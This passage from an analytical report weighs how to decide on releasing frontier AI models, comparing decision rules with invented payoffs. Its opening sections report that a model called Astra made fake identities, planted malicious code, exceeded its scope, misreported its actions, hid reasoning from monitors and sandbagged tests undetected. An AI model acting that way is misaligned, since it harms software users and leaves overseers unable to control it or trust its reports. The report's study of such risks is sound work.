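In AISI's simulation, published later that month, Astra behaved much worse than Sol. It created fake identities, used them to argue against accurate security reviews, and put malicious code into open-source projects. It often asked for permission first, received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes took that as approval. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack. Some of the increase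 over Sol may reflect skill, since a weaker model with the same inclinations would finish fewer attacks. AISI also cautions that Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. Still, an analyst who had seen only the planted-target test would have expected Astra to behave better than Sol here.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol because it has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to put anything incriminating there. When OpenAI simulated Astra's behaviour on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it found about half as many signs of serious misbehaviour as with Sol. But it identified misbehaviour by reading the models' reasoning, so part of the drop could come from Astra revealing less in its reasoning.

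A later test supports the Critical rating. AISI reported on 1 December that Astra had taken over a simulated company network in every completed run, while Sol failed every time (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). The median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. AISI gave the model only an objective, which is close to OpenAI's wording about attacks from a general goal. But the model's safeguards were off, no security team defended the network, and a misconfigured router gave the model a better starting position than AISI had intended.

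None of these percentages is a probability of catastrophe. To get one from AISI's 29.2%, an analyst would need to know how many comparable tasks users set, what share of attacks the safeguards miss, and how often a completed attack leads to disaster. If users set a million such tasks a year, safeguards that miss one attack in 1,000 would let about 290 succeed, while safeguards that miss one in a million would let through an average of 0.3. The tests don't show which miss rate is closer to the truth, and it is even harder to estimate how often a completed attack would lead to disaster.

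### Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and telling users what it had done, according to Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, quoted in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). In some tests it misreported its actions. It also used outside tools and services without asking, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. Persistence makes a model more useful for long jobs but also more likely to exceed its limits, so the model's usefulness and risk probably increased together.

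OpenAI doesn't seem to have published GPT-6.1 Astra's scores or defined the bar, and its next release makes the bar harder to infer. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI kept the same base model for later versions and released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. According to the system card quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work and was better at evading monitors in some tests. So OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra partly for reporting its work badly, then released a model that was worse at this than GPT-6 Astra in at least one respect. GPT-6.1 Astra may have been much worse than either, but outsiders can't check without its scores.

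The decision delayed the benefit to users by several weeks. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims that GPT-6.2 Astra beats GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. Those gains give some idea of what users waited for, though GPT-6.1 might have provided only part of them.

Some employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think newer models should stay unreleased. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous* summarises a November report by Axios, which cited more than two dozen sources. The sources described unreleased models that hid how they reached their answers or gave misleading explanations, and tests in which staff could not always keep a model under control. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models are too powerful* reports that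 staff disagree over whether to release such models, keep them for internal use or stop developing them. These accounts are good evidence that well-placed people are worried, but they give no test scores or probabilities, so they are much weaker evidence of how large the risk is.

An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". That is a reason to list internal use and indefinite withholding as separate options, as in the options for Mythos Preview.

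### One table and seven rules

The payoffs below are invented. "Unsafe" means attackers can use models this capable to cause severe harm despite ordinary safeguards, and "safe" means they can't. Withholding still loses 5 in the unsafe state because rivals' models may cause harm.

| Option | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Full release | 10 | −100 |
| Limited release | 6 | −8 |
| Withhold | 0 | −5 |

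Seven methods that analysts use when probabilities are doubtful give these results:

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Expected utility | Full release if the unsafe state is less likely than 4.2%, limited release from there to 67%, then withholding |
| Break-even analysis | Those two cutoffs, for comparison with whatever evidence there is |
| Maximin | Withhold |
| Worst-case expected utility, with a probability of 1% to 10% | Limited release |
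| Minimax regret | Limited release |
| Risk threshold: at most a 1% added chance of losing 50 or more | No full release if the unsafe state is more than 1% likely |
| Robust decision making | Limited release, with a plan to withdraw it |

### Expected utility and break-even analysis

If q is the probability of the unsafe state, the expected payoffs are 10 − 110q for full release, 6 − 14q for limited release and −5q for withholding. Full release beats limited release when 96q is less than 4, so q must be below about 4.2%.

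An analyst who can't name a single q might say that it lies between 1% and 10%. That range rules out withholding but not limited or full release. She could average over the range, but the result depends on how she weights the values in it, and no test of GPT-6 Astra could show which weighting to use. If she treats every percentage as equally likely, the average is 5.5%, which favors limited release. If she treats every doubling as equally likely, so that 1% to 2% has the same weight as 4% to 8%, the average is 3.9%, which favors full release.

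Expected utility is still hard to abandon, because anyone whose choices are consistent in a fairly weak sense acts as if she had probabilities. Refusing to state them mainly hides them from everyone else. Critics reply that stating a number doesn't create knowledge, and that a company that wants to launch can always find a reason to write 3% instead of 5%.

Break-even analysis clarifies what people disagree about. Someone who prefers withholding to limited release must either believe the unsafe state is more than 67% likely or reject the payoffs. But the payoffs are uncertain too. If the loss from full release in the unsafe state were 1,000 instead of 100, the lower cutoff would fall from 4.2% to 0.4%.

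### Planning for the worst

Maximin picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad, which here is withholding, at −5. The philosopher John Rawls, who used the rule in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), thought it reasonable when people have no sound basis for probabilities, care little about gains above a guaranteed minimum, and face outcomes they could hardly accept. In this example, those conditions give good reason to reject full release but little reason to prefer withholding to limited release, because withholding gives up a gain of 6 in the safe state to avoid an extra loss of 3 in the unsafe one.

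The economist John Harsanyi objected that someone who followed maximin would refuse a much better job in another city because the plane might crash. In the release example, a developer following maximin would still withhold the model even if limited release were worth 6 million in the safe state.

Maximin can account for the dangers of inaction, which critics often say precaution ignores. Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that because of these dangers, a strict precautionary principle would forbid every option. Maximin avoids that problem if the analyst includes the harm that could occur while the company withholds the model. If rivals would do 9 units of harm instead of 5 during that time, maximin would choose limited release. The criticism is fair when an analyst enters zero harm for withholding out of habit.

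Worst-case expected utility, which the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler formalized in 1989, is less extreme. The analyst finds each option's lowest expected payoff across the probabilities she considers credible, then picks the option with the highest one. With q between 1% and 10%, the lowest expected payoffs are −1 for full release, 4.6 for limited release and −0.5 for withholding.

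This rule uses any evidence that narrows the range and is cautious about the uncertainty that remains. However, every option does worse in the unsafe state, so only the top of the range affects the choice here, and whoever sets that value determines the decision. A top value of 4% would lead to full release, while 70% would lead to withholding the model. Experts tend to disagree most about the top of the range, as they did in the epidemic forecasts.

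### Regret and the option list

Regret is the difference between an option's payoff and the best payoff available in the same state. Minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, picks the option whose largest regret is smallest.

| Option | Regret if safe | Regret if unsafe | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 0 | 95 | 95 |
| Limited release | 4 | 3 | 4 |
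| Withhold | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The rule counts missed benefits as regret, including those missed by not acting. It may also suit officials and executives who will later have to explain why they didn't choose something else.

Minimax regret's weakness is that adding an option can change the result even if nobody takes that option. Suppose the company could also withhold the model and spend heavily on repairing other people's software. The payoff would be −6 in the safe state, where the repairs turn out to be unnecessary, and 4 in the unsafe state, where they prevent attacks. The best payoff in the unsafe state therefore rises from −5 to 4. The largest regret rises to 12 for limited release, stays at 10 for withholding, and is 16 for the repair programme. Minimax regret now favours withholding over limited release, although the company has learned nothing new about either.

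Adding an option can reverse the order in which minimax regret ranks two existing options. A defender of the rule could say that regret ought to change because the new option reveals what the company might have achieved, but that doesn't justify the reversal. The company also writes the list of options, so it could add or omit a repair programme to get the answer it wants. An analyst who uses minimax regret should therefore repeat the calculation with plausible options added and removed.

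### Risk thresholds as a rule

A fixed risk threshold forbids any option whose risk is above a set limit. Koessler and colleagues suggest one that caps the increase in the probability that cybercriminals use a system to do a stated amount of damage. The threshold in the table of rules has the same form and forbids any release that adds more than one percentage point to the probability of losing 50 or more. If the unsafe state is 2% likely, the threshold forbids full release, even though full release has a higher expected payoff than limited release (7.8 against 5.7). Limited release never loses as much as 50, so it always passes, as does withholding. The threshold doesn't rank the options that pass.

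The company can agree on a threshold before it knows which model will meet it, and outsiders can then check whether the company acted on the result. A threshold can also prompt changes to a release plan. In the process Koessler and colleagues describe, a company that finds the risk too high adds safety measures and assesses it again, so a company that rules out a full release may find a better limited one.

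A risk threshold requires a probability of harm, and nobody has a reliable one. Koessler and colleagues suggest using a risk model to estimate how capable an AI model must be before the risk exceeds the limit, then setting a capability threshold at that point. Companies can test capabilities much more reliably than they can estimate risk. But the capability threshold is only as good as the risk model, and OpenAI states no probability of harm in its definition of Critical.

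### Testing a plan against many futures

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed robust decision making for problems such as long-term water supply. They start with a candidate plan, calculate how it performs across many possible futures, look for the conditions in which it fails, and revise it. In the release example, the limits on access might fail. The table below assumes that if they do, limited release in the unsafe state loses 100, as much as full release. It shows how far the expected payoff of limited release falls below that of the best option.

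| Probability of the unsafe state | Limits always hold | Limits fail 10% of the time | Limits fail half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| 5% | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 20% | 0 | 0 | 5.0 |
| 50% | 0 | 3.1 | 21.5 |

Limited release is within 4 units of the best option in ten of the twelve cases, full release in six, and withholding in five. Limited release does badly only when the limits often fail and the unsafe state is at least 20% likely. The company can therefore improve the plan by trying to break its own limits after launch and withdrawing the model if they keep failing, which a hosted release allows.

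This is probably the most useful of the seven methods for a developer, because it leads to a better plan and identifies what the company should watch. But counting cases implicitly treats them as equally likely. The margin of 4 is also arbitrary. With a margin of 3, limited release and full release tie at six cases each.

### Häggström's case against risking everything

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising drawbridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing the passenger and his family. He compares this with OpenAI's decision to release GPT-5, which was imminent when he wrote, and finds three differences. The potential benefits and losses from GPT-5 were both far larger, nobody had a reliable probability of the loss, and OpenAI, unlike the driver, did not ask the people it would put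 at risk. Häggström thinks all three differences call for more restraint from OpenAI than from the driver.

The taxi case doesn't favour any particular decision rule, because maximising expected utility also means rejecting a 1% chance of death to save five minutes. Häggström would accept an extinction risk of 10⁻³⁰, since crossing a street may carry a larger one, so he isn't defending maximin. He takes seriously that a one-in-a-million extinction risk means 8,000 expected deaths, but he hesitates to decide by expected value alone when a tiny probability is multiplied by an enormous loss.

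His position is closer to a threshold, with the developer responsible for showing before release that the risk is small. He also warns against applying the threshold to each model separately. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said that he would tolerate a 2% risk of extinction from AI development. If each new model carried a 2% risk, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases.

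Häggström doubts that current testing could ever meet the burden of proof, because testers can't try every situation and a capable model might deceive them. The Astra results give his view some support. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected.

Aaronson defends his 2% by arguing that humanity faces other threats that advanced AI might help avert. Häggström's taxi analogy leaves out this risk of inaction, since the passengers lose only five minutes by waiting. Also, if no evidence can meet the burden of proof, the requirement is in practice a ban. Häggström might accept a ban for the most capable models, but an analyst should then compare it with the other options, taking into account what rivals would do.

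### What OpenAI's reasoning resembles

OpenAI hasn't named a decision rule, but its published reasoning seems closest to a fixed threshold, defined by capabilities and behaviour instead of risk. OpenAI had to add safeguards to GPT-6 Astra because the model reached Critical, and it then judged that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. GPT-6.1 Astra did not meet the standard for staying within its authority and reporting honestly. In August, OpenAI had treated Astra as Critical before it was sure. This is a form of worst-case reasoning, but OpenAI used it to decide on precautions, not on the release.

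In the invented example, minimax regret also recommends releasing Astra with limits. This is weak evidence that OpenAI used this rule, because several rules recommend the same option and OpenAI didn't publish a comparison of regrets. It also didn't publish the probabilities and payoffs needed to calculate expected utility, although Jain said that safety involves a trade-off.

A threshold can restrain a company only if the company can't change it after seeing the results. If, before testing GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI had published the scores the model needed, outsiders could have checked in November whether GPT-6.2 Astra met the same standard.

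## The cases compared and a full analysis worked through

The table below shows how each of the nine cases handled the inputs of a decision model. "Measured" means the figure came from observations, "elicited" means it came from experts or a panel of AI models, and "bounded" means the evidence gave only an upper limit. "Assumed" means an analyst or legislator chose the figure, and "omitted" means the case doesn't include that input. For options and attributes, which are lists, "assumed" means somebody chose what to list.

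| Case | Options | Attributes | Values | Conditional probability | Marginal contribution | Forgone benefits | Time preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, in the patch-or-exploit game | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed | Elicited | Assumed | Assumed | Omitted |
| California's SB 53 | Omitted | Assumed | Omitted | Omitted | Omitted | Omitted | Omitted |
| Jones on growth and extinction | Assumed | Assumed | Measured | Assumed | Omitted | Assumed | Assumed |
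| RHIC collider | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed | Bounded | Bounded | Assumed | Assumed |
| Epidemic forecasts | Omitted | Assumed | Omitted | Elicited | Omitted | Omitted | Omitted |
| OpenAI's open-weight release | Assumed | Assumed | Omitted | Omitted | Measured | Omitted | Omitted |
| Training delays of 2026 | Assumed | Assumed | Omitted | Omitted | Omitted | Omitted | Omitted |
| Bostrom on launch dates | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed | Omitted | Assumed | Assumed |
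| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra | Assumed | Assumed | Omitted | Omitted | Omitted | Omitted | Omitted |

Few rows of the table contain both evidence about risk and an estimate of value. OpenAI tested its open-weight models thoroughly and the epidemic forecasters questioned real experts, but neither weighed the risk against a benefit. Jones and Bostrom weighed both, but used made-up numbers for the risk. Only the collider has an entry in every column. Physicists bounded the risk, and Posner later added the costs and benefits.

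Only outsiders put a figure on forgone benefits, and all their figures were assumptions. OpenAI and Anthropic have sales and usage data that would help, but neither published an estimate, probably because a company can apply a threshold without one.

No case has a measured probability of catastrophe, and six of the nine have nothing on marginal contribution. The two entries marked "measured" are also weaker than they look, because Jones's value of life comes from small risks at work, and OpenAI measured its models' added capability in test scores, which nobody has converted into a probability.

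### An invented release

Suppose a company has finished a model and must decide, on behalf of everyone now alive, what to do with it for one year. Every input in the next table is an assumption. Benefits and added probabilities are relative to holding the model back. A catastrophe again means a million deaths, counted as a loss of $10 trillion.

| Option | Assumed benefit | Assumed added probability | Expected loss | Net value |
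|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | $0 | 0 | $0 | $0 |
| Defenders first | $1 billion | 0.00001 | $0.1 billion | $0.9 billion |
| Hosted release | $3 billion | 0.0001 | $1 billion | $2 billion |
| Open weights | $4 billion | 0.001 | $10 billion | −$6 billion |

Hosted release is the best option. Compared with releasing to defenders first, it adds $2 billion in benefits and $0.9 billion in expected losses. Releasing open weights instead of hosting would add $1 billion in benefits and $9 billion in expected losses. The calculation covers only the first year, and this limitation matters most for open weights because nobody can recall them.

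The probabilities are the least certain inputs, so the analyst should find out how wrong they can be before the choice changes. If all three are multiplied by k, the net values in billions of dollars are 1 − 0.1k for defenders first, 3 − k for hosted release and 4 − 10k for open weights. Open weights beat hosted release when 4 − 10k is more than 3 − k, which is when k is below 1/9. The other switching points are calculated the same way. The last column repeats the calculation for extinction, with a loss of $80,000 trillion (8 billion people at $10 million each).

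| Best option | k if a catastrophe costs $10 trillion | k if it costs $80,000 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Below 0.11 | Below 0.000014 |
| Hosted release | 0.11 to 2.2 | 0.000014 to 0.00028 |
| Defenders first | 2.2 to 10 | 0.00028 to 0.00125 |
| Hold back | Above 10 | Above 0.00125 |

With the smaller loss, hosted release stays best while its added probability is between about 1 in 90,000 and 1 in 4,500. This 20-fold range is much narrower than the experts' disagreement in the survey on epidemics, where the middle half of the estimates covered a 200-fold range. A 200-fold range centred on k = 1 runs from 0.07 to 14, and each of the four options is best for some value of k in that range.

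### If the catastrophe is extinction

The extinction loss is 8,000 times larger, so every switching point is 8,000 times lower. At the original probabilities, the defenders-first option has a net value of minus $799 billion, and the company should hold the model back. Even defenders-first would be better than holding back only if it added less than 1 in 80 million to the probability of extinction. The value placed on a life hardly matters, because holding back would still be best at $100,000 per life.

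The two losses should have different probabilities, since a release is much more likely to contribute to a million deaths than to human extinction. The model should therefore assign the larger loss to only a share of catastrophes. If more than about 1 in 6,500 catastrophes would be extinctions, releasing to defenders first replaces hosted release as the best option. If the share is above about 1 in 900, the company should hold back. Nobody has evidence that could distinguish between these two shares.

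As Jones's model suggests, a more dangerous AI model would probably also bring larger benefits. If every catastrophe were an extinction and the probabilities stayed at their original values, all the benefits would have to be more than 3,600 times larger for hosted release to be the best option again. That would put the benefits of hosted release at $10.8 trillion in one year, and few single releases are likely to be worth that much.

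### Changing the benefits

Hosted release remains the best option if the analyst multiplies all three benefits by the same number, anywhere between 0.45 and nine, and keeps the original risks. If only the benefit of hosted release changes, it can fall from $3 billion to $1.9 billion before the defenders-first option overtakes it. The benefit could easily be that low if the $3 billion includes work that users could do just as well with an existing model.

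The example also leaves out ordinary crime, which could change the choice even if no catastrophe occurs. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) estimates that public access to a model with the hacking ability of Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year to the world's losses from cybercrime. In the example, hosted release leads the defenders-first option by only $1.1 billion, so counting less than 2% of that $68 billion against hosted release would reverse their order.

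The $68 billion is a rough figure. Anterola and colleagues chose most of the inputs themselves and scaled them to an estimate of $500 billion a year in existing cybercrime losses. Those losses could be as low as $100 billion or as high as $1 trillion. They also didn't account for AI that helps defenders. About 73% of the added loss comes from phishing, email fraud and common malware, where they think defensive AI is most advanced. If defenders prevented all of that and existing losses were $100 billion, the added loss would still be about $3.7 billion.

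The estimate also compares the model with a world without AI, which is a more serious problem for a release decision. Criminals already have other models, so one release would add only part of the $68 billion. The analyst could ignore that part only if it were very small.

### Changing the chance of a rival's release

Now suppose a rival may publish the parameters of an equivalent model at the start of the year, whatever the company does. If that happens, the company's own release adds no risk, and the rival's model provides 80% of the benefits. The table gives the net values in billions of dollars.

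| Chance that the rival publishes | Defenders first | Hosted release | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 2.00 | −6.00 |
| 50% | 0.55 | 1.30 | −2.60 |
| 90% | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.12 |
| 100% | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

Open weights become the best option only if the rival is more than about 97.6% likely to publish and the two models are almost perfect substitutes for an attacker. Even if the rival is certain to publish, hosted release would be the best option again if about 2% of the original risk remained, perhaps because the company's model is easier to run or adapt. Tse and colleagues warn that comparing models at the time of release isn't enough to determine how much harm will follow, because people can later train away a model's protections.

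How the rival releases its model also matters. If the rival offers only a hosted model, it still provides most of the benefits, but the company's open weights would add nearly all of their original risk. The net value of releasing the weights would fall from minus $6 billion to minus $7.4 billion. The analyst therefore can't use a forecast that "someone else will release it anyway" unless it specifies how.

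### Which inputs change the choice

The next table ranks the inputs by how much each can affect the choice when the others stay at their original values. The ranges come from earlier cases where possible and from judgment otherwise. Another analyst could reasonably order the middle of the table differently.

| Input | Range tried | Best options within the range |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the catastrophe | 100,000 deaths to extinction | All four |
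| Added probabilities | 0.07 to 14 times the assumed values | All four |
| Whose gains and losses count | The company's owners, everyone alive, or later generations too | Hosted release, hold back |
| Ordinary harm added by hosted release | $0 to $5 billion | Hosted release, defenders first |
| Benefits | A third to three times the assumed values | Hosted release, defenders first |
| Risk of open weights relative to hosted release | 1 to 30 times | Hosted release, open weights |
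| Value of a life | $5 million to $15 million | Hosted release |
| Chance that a rival publishes | 0 to 95% | Hosted release |
| Discount rate, for harm up to 20 years away | 0 to 10% | Hosted release |

The third row uses the shares of benefit and loss from this report's first section. The owners and the public both choose hosted release here, but if k rose to 5, the public would choose defenders first while the owners would still choose hosted release.

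Changing one input at a time can make a decision look safer than it is. Halving the benefits leaves hosted release best, at $0.5 billion against $0.4 billion for defenders first. Doubling the probabilities also leaves it best. But with both changes, hosted release loses $0.5 billion and defenders first gains $0.3 billion.

Landolt and colleagues dealt with this problem in their game by varying each success rate from many starting points. The defender's rates for writing and testing patches had the most effect on the defender's welfare, and the attacker's rate for copying an exploit from a patch had the least. The size of each effect also varied a lot with the starting point, which suggests that the inputs interact strongly. They ran this check before asking their panel for estimates, and other analysts should do the same, because the check shows which estimates deserve the most work.

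### What research can and cannot narrow

Some of these inputs are uncertain because nobody has collected the data, and some because they concern events that have never happened. Others are choices about what matters. An input is unestimable if current evidence can justify only a wide range or an assumption, not a specific number.

| Input | Why it is uncertain | What the analyst can do |
|---|---|---|
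| Benefits of each option | Missing data | Study early users and compare results with existing models |
| Failures of filters and access checks | Missing data | Pay outsiders to attack them, and audit identity checks and stolen accounts |
| Ordinary harm | Missing data | Use incident reports and insurance claims |
| A rival's release | Missing data, and a decision the rival has not made | Measure past lags and try several probabilities |
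| Weights, value of a life, whose losses count, discount rate | Values | Show the result for each position the decision-maker takes seriously |
| Chance that a serious attack becomes a catastrophe | Few or no precedents | Estimate the early steps and give a range for the rest |
| Loss of control, and the share of catastrophes that would be extinctions | No precedents | Give the break-even value and make no claim to know the true one |
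| Events nobody has thought of | No precedents | Write new scenarios and state that the list is incomplete |

Research would help most with the middle of the ranking. The size of the catastrophe, which ranks at the top, depends largely on unprecedented events, and the added probabilities depend partly on them. Surveys can measure what people value, but they can't settle whether a decision-maker should count later generations. Carpenter and colleagues argue that even a careful analysis will leave out some events.

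For this reason, Anterola and colleagues estimate a dollar figure for hacking but not for biological attacks, where they judge the evidence too thin and instead identify what is missing. They calculate that to bring the added harm from hacking down to $1 billion a year, limiting access to trusted users would have to cut criminals' use to about 1.5% of what public access allows. Auditors can check whether the limits meet that threshold, although the 1.5% is only as reliable as the $68 billion estimate it is based on.

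Even imperfect research on k can be worth a lot. Suppose the company thinks k is equally likely to be 0.1, 1 or 10. At the average of 3.7, defenders first is the best single choice, with an expected value of $0.63 billion. Learning k before choosing would let the company pick open weights if k were 0.1 and hosted release if it were 1. If k were 10, the company would gain nothing from any option. Its expected value would then average $1.67 billion across the three cases, so knowing k is worth about $1 billion.

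The company could also learn k by starting cautiously. If it gave the model to defenders for six months and then chose the best option for the rest of the year, it would expect about $1.15 billion. This assumes that benefits and risks build up evenly and that defenders' use reveals k. The second assumption is optimistic, since Project Glasswing taught Anthropic little about how criminals would attack its filters. The company would also need to be very sure of the result before publishing the parameters.

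### Whether the numbers give false precision

The net value of $2 billion and the switching point of 2.2 were calculated from invented inputs, and a busy executive may remember the figures but forget that the inputs were invented. Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical risk scores can hide uncertainty and seem more precise than they are, especially when people use them to compare different kinds of risk.

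False precision can also change the decision. An analyst who enters only the middle value, k = 1, will recommend hosted release, but will recommend defenders first after also entering the 0.1 and 10 from the example above.

The structure of a model can be wrong even when its inputs are right. Anterola and colleagues point out that multiplying the chances of each step in an attack understates the risk if attackers have several ways to complete a step. If three independent routes each have a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 27%. An analyst who entered 10% for that step would report a little over a third of the correct risk.

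Verbal labels don't solve the problem. Ziosi and colleagues note that the EU's code of practice lets developers describe a risk with a label such as "moderate". But people could call the risk moderate whether k is 1 or 5, and the best option is different for each value.

In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (August 2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues suggest a more useful test than whether a model is precise. They worry that a developer can now produce a polished safety document, partly with AI, that the decision-maker doesn't really understand. They borrow the philosopher Catherine Elgin's idea of a "felicitous falsehood", a simplification that isn't literally true but is true enough to help people understand something.

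Treating every catastrophe as a $10 trillion loss may be accurate enough for this decision, although real catastrophes would vary in size. If they would all cost between $1.1 trillion and $22 trillion, the simplification doesn't change the choice, because hosted release is best throughout that range. But it fails if more than 1 in 6,500 catastrophes would be extinctions. Before she relies on the result, the decision-maker should know that it depends on this fraction and that nobody can estimate it.

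Barrett and colleagues would also have her list what she doesn't understand and record whether the decision depends on each item. In the example, she could leave the discount rate to an economist because no plausible rate changes the choice. But the choice does depend on the share of catastrophes that would be extinctions. They would have her resolve a gap like that, find good grounds for trusting someone else's judgment, or treat it as a reason not to decide yet. The last option has a drawback, because not deciding usually means holding the model back for the time being.

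They also recommend looking for arguments that hold up only because someone left out an awkward fact or set the scope too narrowly. In the invented example, the case for hosted release looks fairly solid only if the analyst leaves out ordinary cybercrime.

The paper tests its method on a fictional robotics company that wants to use an AI coding agent. In its draft safety case, the company promised to keep a risk below 1 in 10,000, and the review found that nobody had derived this target or assessed how confident they were of meeting it. The team also replaced the original decision, whether to deploy the agent, with a less risky one about investing in more controls and evidence. These results are encouraging, but they come from a role-play by a small team over 12 weeks. The team designed tests of a decision-maker's understanding but did not try them on anyone, so there is no evidence yet that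 the method leads to better decisions.

One of their proposed tests would suit a release model well. Before the decision-maker sees the results, the analyst asks her to predict what would happen to the choice if the benefits halved or the probabilities tripled. If she can't, she shouldn't rely on the $2 billion figure. If she can, she probably understands the decision better than she would have without the model, even though every input is an assumption.

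Such a model seems likely to make people's judgment more rigorous if they report its switching points, but reporting its totals would probably mislead them. "Hosted release is worth $2 billion" is falsely precise. It is more honest to say that hosted release is best if it adds between 1 in 90,000 and 1 in 4,500 to the probability of a catastrophe that kills about a million people, if almost none of these catastrophes would be extinctions, and if it adds less than about $1 billion of ordinary harm. An executive who disagrees with the recommendation can then say which condition she rejects.
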